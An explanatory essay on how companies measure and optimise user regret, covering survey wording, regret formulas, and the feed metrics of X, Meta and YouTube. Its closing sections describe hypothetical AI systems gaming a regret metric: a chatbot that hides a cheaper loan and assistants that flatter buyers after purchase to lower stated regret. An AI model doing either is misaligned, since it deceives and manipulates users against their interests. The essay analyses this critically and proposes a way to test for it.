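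Small changes of wording can alter what people report about their own lives. In a study she described in 1975, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus asked some people whether they got headaches "frequently" and others whether they got them "occasionally", and asked both groups how often. The first group reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week and the second 0.7. Asking "How often do you lose track of time on this app?" presupposes that people do.

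People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In a survey experiment published by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in 1981, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. If a company asks users to agree or disagree with "I regret this session", some will agree out of habit or politeness.

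The Decision Regret Scale reverses two of its five statements to offset this tendency, but the offset is only partial because the other three run the opposite way. Someone who ticks "agree" for all five scores 45, which counts as moderate to strong regret.

Answers may also depend partly on whether a statement is reversed, not only on how much regret the person feels. In *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022) asked Italian students to imagine everyday choices, such as watching a film or cleaning the house. Answers to the two reversed statements resembled each other more than a shared level of regret could explain. Researchers found the same with the Chinese and German versions of the scale.

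Some scales leave out half of the possible answers. Towers and colleagues' scale ran from "I don't regret it much" to "I regret it immensely". That suited a question about the greatest regret of a person's life, but a company that used the scale after every session would never learn that anyone was glad. Meta's question about whether a video was worth the viewer's time has the opposite fault. Its answers run from "Completely" to "Not at all", so a video that made no difference and one that made someone lose sleep can both get the lowest mark.

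Suppose one feed leaves five people slightly better off (+1) and five much worse off (−2), while another makes no difference to ten people. On a scale that includes harm, the first feed averages −0.5 and the second 0, so the second is better. If the scale stops at 0, the five people who were harmed count as 0, so the first feed averages 0.5 and seems better.

What people judge depends on which alternative the question names. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* describes an adapted scale on which relatives rated statements such as "I wish she would have chosen a different surgeon". A husband could agree with that and still be glad his wife had the operation. A survey would need to ask about the surgeon and the operation separately to record both kinds of regret.

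Answers also depend on what comes just before the question. Students in Sevdalis and Harvey's experiments reported less regret after a few easy anagrams, and Papé and Martinez's students leaned towards regretting whichever sale they had heard about last. A company that puts its regret question at the end of a long survey may get lower regret scores just because of that placement.

### Calling heavy use an addiction

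Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood studied a more loaded word, "addiction", in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Scientific Reports, 2025). They first surveyed 380 American Instagram users. Of these, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction, according to the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction*, 2025). Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media are partly responsible for the overestimate. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

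They then ran an experiment with 824 other users. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) explains that one group read a warning from the US Surgeon General that frequent, excessive use is addictive, and reflected on their own "addictive" use. The other group answered the questions without doing either. The first group felt less in control of their use and put more blame on both themselves and the app. They also recalled more failed attempts to cut down, although two minutes of reading can't have changed how often they had tried.

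The experiment didn't measure regret, but people who blame themselves more will probably regret more. If so, people will report more regret when a survey mentions addiction, or when they take it just after a news story about addiction, even if the product hasn't changed.

It is less clear that the word itself was responsible. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the control group did no reflecting. Spending two minutes thinking about one's Instagram "habit" might also have made people feel less in control, and a third group that did this would have tested whether the word mattered. Anderson and Wood report only a slight effect on how positive people found the experience.

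### A question chosen because it predicts return

Companies can choose between wordings by checking which one best predicts something they can observe. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta did this in *Retentive Relevance* (2026) with three questions shown straight after a video. Meta already asked two of them, one about interests and one about time well spent. The new one was "How likely or unlikely are you to return" to the platform "to view more posts like this?" The researchers collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries.

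They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model that used only people's characteristics and recorded behaviour was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding the answer about whether the video was worth their time left it at 78%.

The new question predicts return better because it is about return, but this doesn't make the question about time a worse measure of benefit. The tenant who learned to fix a dripping tap could correctly say that the video was completely worth his time and that he was unlikely to return for more like it, because his tap no longer drips. Our viewer could correctly say at midnight that the videos were barely worth her time and that she was very likely to be back, since people with a self-control problem can predict that they will return to something they would rather leave alone.

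People who gave higher ratings on one question did tend to give higher ratings on the other (a correlation of 0.63). The correlation was stronger for topics such as learning and do-it-yourself (0.69) than for topics such as celebrities and fashion (0.51).

Bakhshi and colleagues also used predicted answers to the new question in ranking videos for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and reports of objectionable content fell by 1.4%. The fall in reports is some evidence that people saw less of what they disliked, and is better evidence of benefit than the extra sessions. The paper's subtitle is about capturing "Long-Term User Value", but Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a two-week trial can't establish any long-run effect on users.

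### Liking the film or liking the website

People can also transfer their feelings about a product to what they chose with it. Schaffer, O'Donovan and Höllerer (2018), in *Easy to Please*, point out that in earlier studies of recommendation software, people's satisfaction with their choices was hard to distinguish from their opinion of the software. This may be because a sleek page put people in a good mood, or because some people are easy to please.

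Schaffer and colleagues had 526 people rate how much they would enjoy ten randomly chosen films, then use a film website and pick at least five films they hadn't seen. Satisfaction with the chosen films had a correlation of 0.39 with opinions of the website. The correlation fell to 0.06, which could be chance, when the researchers instead used how much higher people rated their chosen films than the random ones.

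Suppose Ann gives random films an average of 5 out of 7 and her chosen films a 6, while Ben gives random films a 2 and his chosen films a 5. Ben seems to have benefited more from the website, even though Ann sounds more satisfied. The comparison is a little unfair to Ann, because her ratings could rise by only two points. All these ratings were forecasts, since nobody had watched the films yet. A company could use the same method with later verdicts by asking each user about a few randomly chosen sessions as well as the one it wants to evaluate.

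Schaffer and colleagues asked people separately whether they understood the software's recommendations, trusted them, felt in control of them and found them effective. The answers had correlations above 0.95, so the extra questions added little information.

### Who answers

Even with a well-worded question, a company learns only about the people who answer. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys at random, including after videos that people had skipped, and let people decline to answer. They gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom reply.

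Suppose a feed has 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users, and 100 heavy users and 20 light users answer a survey. The heavy users give an average rating of 4 out of 5, and the light users give a 2. The plain average is 3.7, but it falls to 3.0 if each group counts equally. Equal weighting corrects for the shortage of light users, but not for any difference between the 20 who answered and the 980 who didn't. If the unhappiest light users close every survey they see, the true average is below 3.0. People who have already deleted the app, perhaps because they regretted using it, won't see the survey.

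A company can also exclude people who do answer. Bakhshi and colleagues left out everyone who chose the neutral option when they trained a model to predict replies to their new question, because including them made the predictions worse. Leaving them out may be sensible for ranking videos, but an estimate of how many people benefit has to include those who felt no difference.

Chatbot companies often wait for users to volunteer an opinion. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined the feedback forms in 32 AI products and found that they were often hard to find and used unclear terms. People who find the form probably had a stronger reason than most to look.

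### Three questions for the next afternoon

If a company wanted to know whether the late night had benefited our viewer, it could ask her these three questions the following afternoon:

1. If you hadn't watched videos here from 10:30 to midnight last night, what would you most likely have done?
2. Counting both last night and today, were you better off watching, worse off, or about the same?
3. What, if anything, would you want to change on another night like that?

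The first question is about one evening, because people can judge a single choice more easily than a habit. "Watched" is neutral, whereas "scrolled" or "spent" might hint at waste. The times come from the app's records, since people are bad at remembering how long something lasted. The wording includes "most likely" because people asked what they would rather have done may describe an ideal evening, like the man who pictured himself playing his guitar. She should answer in her own words, because a list of worthy activities would suggest she ought to have been doing one of them.

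The second question includes "counting both last night and today" so that she considers her enjoyment as well as her tiredness. It uses "better off" and "worse off" to measure benefit and harm directly, without the self-blame that "regret" adds. It includes both so that neither seems to be the expected answer, and the company should vary which comes first. The company should also offer "I can't tell", because otherwise people who don't know will choose "about the same".

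The third question lets her say that she would stop earlier, see different videos or keep her phone in the kitchen. The words "if anything" also let her say that the evening was fine. "Would you want to" asks for her preference, while "will you" would ask for a prediction and "should you" might lead her to admit fault.

None of these questions would reveal a trap, because each one assumes her friends stay on the app. The company would have to ask separately whether she would prefer that nobody had it. Before using any of the questions, the company should try them on a few people and ask what they took each one to mean, as Bakhshi and colleagues did with eight volunteers.

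## What happens when a system is built to minimise regret

A company that has found a question it trusts can also train its product on the answers to make suggestions people won't regret. Economists and engineers have tried to minimise regret since the 1950s, but they often use the word for a calculated quantity rather than a feeling.

### Three formulas

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 for people who have to choose without knowing the odds. The regret of option a in situation s is the payoff they miss by not having picked the best option for that situation:

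r(a, s) = best payoff possible in s − payoff of a in s

Economists use the term minimax regret for a rule in which people work out the largest regret each option could bring and choose the option for which it is smallest. The rule is a method for choosing and doesn't predict how people will feel.

Regret theory does concern a feeling. David Bell published a version of it in 1982, and so, independently, did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, the critic of *Nudge*. It describes people who expect to compare what they get with what they could have had, and who choose with that in mind. In a simplified form, each outcome is worth

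V = x − k(y − x) if y is larger than x, and V = x otherwise

Here x is what the person gets, y is what the rejected option would have given her, and k is how much missing out bothers her. She picks the option with the higher average V. Loomes and Sugden's own version also includes the pleasure of having picked the better option.

Engineers use the word for the running costs of a bandit algorithm, which takes its name from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Such software tries out different headlines or videos and learns which brings the best results. Its cumulative regret after T choices is

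R = Tμ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average rewards of the options it picked. If people click on one headline 6% of the time and on another 4% of the time, and the software shows the worse one 300 times in 1,000, its regret is 300 × 0.02 = 6 clicks. This is an entry in the accounts. If the reward is minutes watched, an algorithm with almost no regret is one that has found the videos that keep our viewer up until midnight.

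### A rule that picks the unusual film

Savage's rule for minimising regret doesn't always lead to cautious choices. Suppose an app has no information about a user's taste and can suggest either a familiar comedy or an unusual film.

| | Payoff if she loves unusual films | Payoff if she doesn't | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar comedy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Unusual film | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

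A cautious designer might use the worst-case rule, which picks the option whose worst payoff is highest, in this case the comedy. Minimax regret picks the film, because her regret would be 6 if she missed a wonderful evening and only 2 if she sat through a poor one.

The rule can even lead to rash choices, because it ignores the odds. If only one viewer in twenty loved unusual films, the unusual film would be worth 2.4 on average and the comedy 4, but minimax regret would still select the unusual film.

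### Why stated regret favours the usual choice

Savage's formula counts a missed chance the same as a loss. People usually don't feel the two equally, at least at first. The students Kahneman and Tversky asked expected an investor who lost money by buying a stock to feel worse than one who lost it by keeping a stock. When people look back over their lives, though, they more often mention regretting what they didn't do.

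In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found a similar preference for doing nothing. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented it but could itself be fatal. Many were reluctant to vaccinate a child even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill than the disease. They were even more reluctant when told that the deaths would all fall in a particular risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify its members. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to an equal or smaller harm from acting.

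Researchers disagree about how far the bias extends to real vaccination. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the earlier questions had exaggerated it. In their study, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the two risks were equal. Participants' intentions depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some towards the vaccine and others away from it. The review by Brewer and colleagues fits this explanation better than it fits a general dislike of acting, since people who expected to regret skipping a healthy behaviour were more likely to intend to do it.

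People seem to regret a choice most reliably when it departs from what is normal. In 1992 Itamar Simonson had shoppers think about how they would feel if they had chosen wrongly. This made them more likely to prefer an expensive, well-known brand to a cheaper, obscure one, and to buy something already on sale rather than wait for a better sale that might never come. Like the investor who loses money on IBM, a buyer let down by a famous brand can tell herself that anyone would have bought it.

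Default settings benefit in the same way. Someone who keeps the settings an app came with hardly feels she made a decision, so she has little to blame herself for. A recommender that learns from stated regret will therefore tend to favour famous brands and default settings, even where they are no better than the alternatives.

A 1996 experiment by Marcel Zeelenberg, Jane Beattie and colleagues showed an important exception. They offered people a risky gamble and a safer one that participants found about equally attractive. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. People who expected to learn the risky gamble's result even if they turned it down were more likely to choose it.

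Regret theory explains why. Suppose k is 0.5 and a woman can either take £45 for certain or bet on a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. The bet is worth £100 to her if she wins. If she loses, she knows that she gave up £45, so the bet is worth −0.5 × £45 = −£22.50. Its average value is £38.75.

If the coin is tossed only when she bets, the certain £45 brings no regret and she takes it. But suppose she will see the toss either way. Half the time she will learn she missed out on another £55, and her £45 will then feel like £45 − 0.5 × £55 = £17.50. The safe choice is now worth only £31.25 to her on average, so she bets.

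Expected regret therefore makes people cautious mainly when caution keeps them from finding out what they missed. Most recommendations meet this condition. A user who is offered a comedy doesn't usually find out the next day that she would have loved a film the app didn't suggest.

### A perfect score for playing safe

The company doesn't find out either, which is a bigger problem than the psychology. It can ask people whether they regret following a suggestion, but not whether they regret missing one it never made.

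Suppose an app can suggest either the comedy or the film from the earlier example. Of its 1,000 users, 400 love unusual films and 600 don't. Everyone watches whatever the app suggests, and they regret it if and only if they know about the other option and it would have been better for them. Everyone knows about the comedy, but nobody has heard of the film unless the app suggests it.

| | App always suggests the comedy | App always suggests the film |
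|---|---|---|
| Users who regret what they watched | 0 | 600 |
| Average payoff | 4 | 5.2 |
| Loss from suggestions people regret | 0 | 600 × 2 = 1,200 |
| Loss from missed chances | 400 × 6 = 2,400 | 0 |
| Total loss | 2,400 | 1,200 |

An app that minimises stated regret will always suggest the comedy. It gets a perfect score, but its users lose an average of 1.2 points each. A careers chatbot that never suggests an unusual job could score just as well, and so could a health app that never mentions a treatment that greatly helps a minority of patients.

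Adding the missed chances corrects the mistake. The film's total loss is then lower by 1,200, which equals the extra benefit it brings to 1,000 users. This works only if the company counts the size of each loss. If it counted only cases, it would find 400 missed chances for the comedy and 600 regretted suggestions for the film, and would choose the comedy again. A regret rating doesn't show how large a loss was, so the company would also need to ask how much better or worse off each person was.

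To learn about missed chances, the software has to give some users those chances. It could suggest the film to 100 users picked at random, of whom about 40 would love it, and infer that about 400 of the full 1,000 would. More generally, the software can divide each answer by the probability that it made that suggestion, so that one answer about a suggestion with a 10% chance counts for ten. This is inverse propensity weighting, which *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists among the ways researchers correct for bias in records of user behaviour. This method can't help with a suggestion the software never makes, because there are no answers to weight.

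The test will also give about 60 people a poor evening. A team that looks only at stated regret will see those 60 complaints and none of the benefit, so it has a reason to stop testing. Stopping would be a pity for films. But nobody should suggest jobs or treatments at random without people's agreement, so a company may have to rely on clinical trials or on the experience of people who found the option themselves.

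### Unregretted seconds on X

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X, has come closest to making minimal regret a company's stated goal. That December, according to Gizmodo's *No Regrets*, he told users that he had heard many people say they regretted spending two hours on TikTok, and that he wanted to optimise for "unregretted true human user minutes". In January 2026, according to Telangana Today's *Elon Musk says X will open its algorithm to public* (2026), he said the goal was "to maximise unregretted user-seconds".

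Maximising unregretted time is different from minimising regret. If a redesign increases a user's time on X from 60 minutes a day, of which she regrets 10, to 120 minutes, of which she regrets 60, her unregretted time rises from 50 minutes to 60. The redesign is a success by Musk's measure, although she now regrets six times as many minutes. The measure also gives no value to time away from X, so an hour of sleep scores lower than a mildly pleasant hour of posts.

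Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook data scientist whom Gizmodo quotes, made a different objection, that content people don't regret is much easier to produce than experiences they find positive. A company can therefore meet the target without doing users much good.

Little is known about how X measures regret, if it does. Media Matters (2023), a campaign group critical of Musk, pointed out that it wasn't clear what the metric meant, although Musk had called it the one "that matters most". In May 2023 he ran a poll asking users how "compelling" their feed was compared with six months earlier. Gizmodo reports that 49.5% said it was better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse. Those shares add up to 103.6%, so at least one is wrong. The poll also counted only people who saw his posts and chose to vote, and it didn't measure regret, since users can easily find a feed compelling and still regret using it.

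X's published usage figure does not subtract time that people wished they had spent elsewhere. Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*, reports a seven-day average of 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours. However, in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*, Musk complained, without giving numbers, that negativity "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time".

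X's published code offers a better view of what the feed rewards. The description that X (2026) released with its code in May lists 15 actions that a model predicts for each post, such as liking it, replying to it or spending time on it. The score is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is its weight. None of the 15 actions is answering a survey. The closest to regret are marking a post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it, but people do these on the spot to show dislike. Our viewer liked her videos, so she would have done none of these, and the sum doesn't include her "I wish I hadn't" the next morning.

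The weights have since moved against unwanted posts. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code as it stood around the start of December 2026, lists a like at 0.708 points and a "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. On those figures, a 1% chance that a user will mark a post "not interested" outweighs a 50% chance that they will like it. This probably spares people some posts they would regret, but it falls far short of asking them what they regret.

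A company could still be using a regret measure that it hasn't made public. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 places where it relied on models, lists or settings that X hadn't published. The parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer also point out that outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

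Recent announcements suggest that X is still looking for a better measure. *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reports that in June Musk called for "a complete overhaul of the algorithm". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) says that in October he described models that would better predict how long people look at a post and whether they read to the end. Both are measures of attention, and X has published no results on regret.

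### What Facebook and YouTube ask

In May 2019, Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that Facebook was using its "worth your time" surveys to choose which links to show. The company extended this to photos and videos in August. The software predicts whether someone will find a post worthwhile from signals that include who posted it, what type of post it is and how others have reacted. Gupta (2021) wrote in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that Facebook would move posts up the feed if they were like those people found worth their time, and down if they were like those people didn't.

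Gupta adds that the surveys largely take place outside the immediate reaction to a post. That makes them closer to a later verdict than a like is, though Gupta doesn't say how much later they come. The announcement gave no results, and the survey answers are only one of many signals. Meta says the feed uses over 100 prediction models, arranged in groups, with the most frequently used models in the first group. "Worth your time" appears to be in the second, below predictions of whether someone will share a post or spend time looking at it.

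Meta has published results for its other question, about how well a Reels video matches a viewer's interests. In a test on more than 10 million users, training on the answers raised the number of high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. This shows that a company can improve a survey score at scale. But people gave these ratings while still in the feed, and Meta didn't ask them the next day, so the results don't show whether viewers were better off or only watched for longer.

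YouTube's "valued watchtime" counts the minutes of a video only if the viewer gives it four or five stars in a survey. YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers it didn't survey, and keeps some real answers out of the training to check the predictions. The company says it turned to surveys because it had rewarded misleading thumbnails when it measured clicks, and had counted late nights of random videos as a success when it measured watch time.

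The surveys probably don't solve the problem of late nights. Our viewer would have given each of her videos a four at 11:15, so all ninety of her minutes would count as valued. An early version of the survey may have come closer. Arab News reports that YouTube used it to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently, to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing. That question makes people compare a video with other videos, though not with going to bed.

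YouTube doesn't treat satisfaction as enough reason to recommend a video. Someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company says it still doesn't want to recommend them. It has reported how much less people watch such material since it began demoting it, but not whether people regret less of what they watch. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the system had focused on satisfaction since 2016. Mozilla, which campaigns for changes to YouTube's recommendations, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being.

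Zou and colleagues try to do without a survey in daily use. They study "tolerance", which is when people continue with something after realising they don't want it, such as speeding through a video in the hope that it improves. Ordinary software records this as interest. On a video platform with millions of users, they relabelled this behaviour so that the software distinguished it from real interest, and the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. Wasting less time would itself benefit users, but the return rate can't confirm that they benefited. The same limitation applied when Meta chose a survey question because it predicted return.

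### Lowering regret without helping

Any of these companies could improve its score in ways that don't help users. In Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values* (2022), a former engineer at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter describes how this happened with earlier measures. Optimising for watch time at YouTube led to needlessly long videos, and optimising for replies at Twitter brought toxic posts to the top of the feed. Nobody had to intend these results, because the software selected whatever raised the number.

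The easiest way to minimise regret is to hide the alternatives. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot where to borrow £10,000 for a year. It mentions a lender charging 9% and leaves out one charging 6%. She pays £300 more than she had to but doesn't regret it, because she has never heard of the cheaper loan. Savage's formula has the same weakness. Deleting the unusual film from the table reduces the comedy's largest regret from 6 to 0, though the comedy is no better. The system has to hide the option itself, however, because people who know about an option but never see its result may overestimate it and regret missing it more.

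A product can also reduce regret by lowering expectations. A film that an app introduces as "nothing special" may get a better score than the same film introduced with praise, especially if the survey asks whether it was "worth it", which many people take to mean better than they expected. But a true warning can help users if it comes before they decide. A patient who hears that the first month after an operation will be painful can prepare for it or decide against the operation. If she hears this after deciding, it may change only her rating.

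An assistant can reduce stated regret by praising a choice after it is made, when people already have reasons to make the best of it. A chatbot that answers "I bought the laptop" with "Great choice, you clearly did your research" gives the buyer another reason. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulations stop an assistant from earning a high rating with false promises, but a real assistant can often still talk to the user after the outcome and explain why a disappointing laptop was a sensible purchase. Such reassurance is sometimes kind, since someone who chose carefully and was unlucky deserves to hear that it wasn't her fault. But an assistant that scores better by comforting people has an incentive to say this to everyone.

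A product can also reduce regret by making decisions for the user. People tend to feel less regret when they don't blame themselves, so a feed that plays the next video automatically may cause less regret than one that makes the viewer press a button each time, even if both keep her up until midnight. She may be angry with the app instead, and a survey about regret won't measure that.

A company can test how much its chatbot can lower reported regret without giving better advice. Among people who bought a particular laptop on the chatbot's recommendation, it could have the chatbot congratulate a random half the day before the survey. If 20% of that half report regret, compared with 28% of the other buyers, the congratulations lowered reported regret by eight percentage points without improving anyone's purchase. If the next version of the chatbot also lowers regret by eight points, the team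 should read what it tells people after they buy, since those messages may explain the drop.
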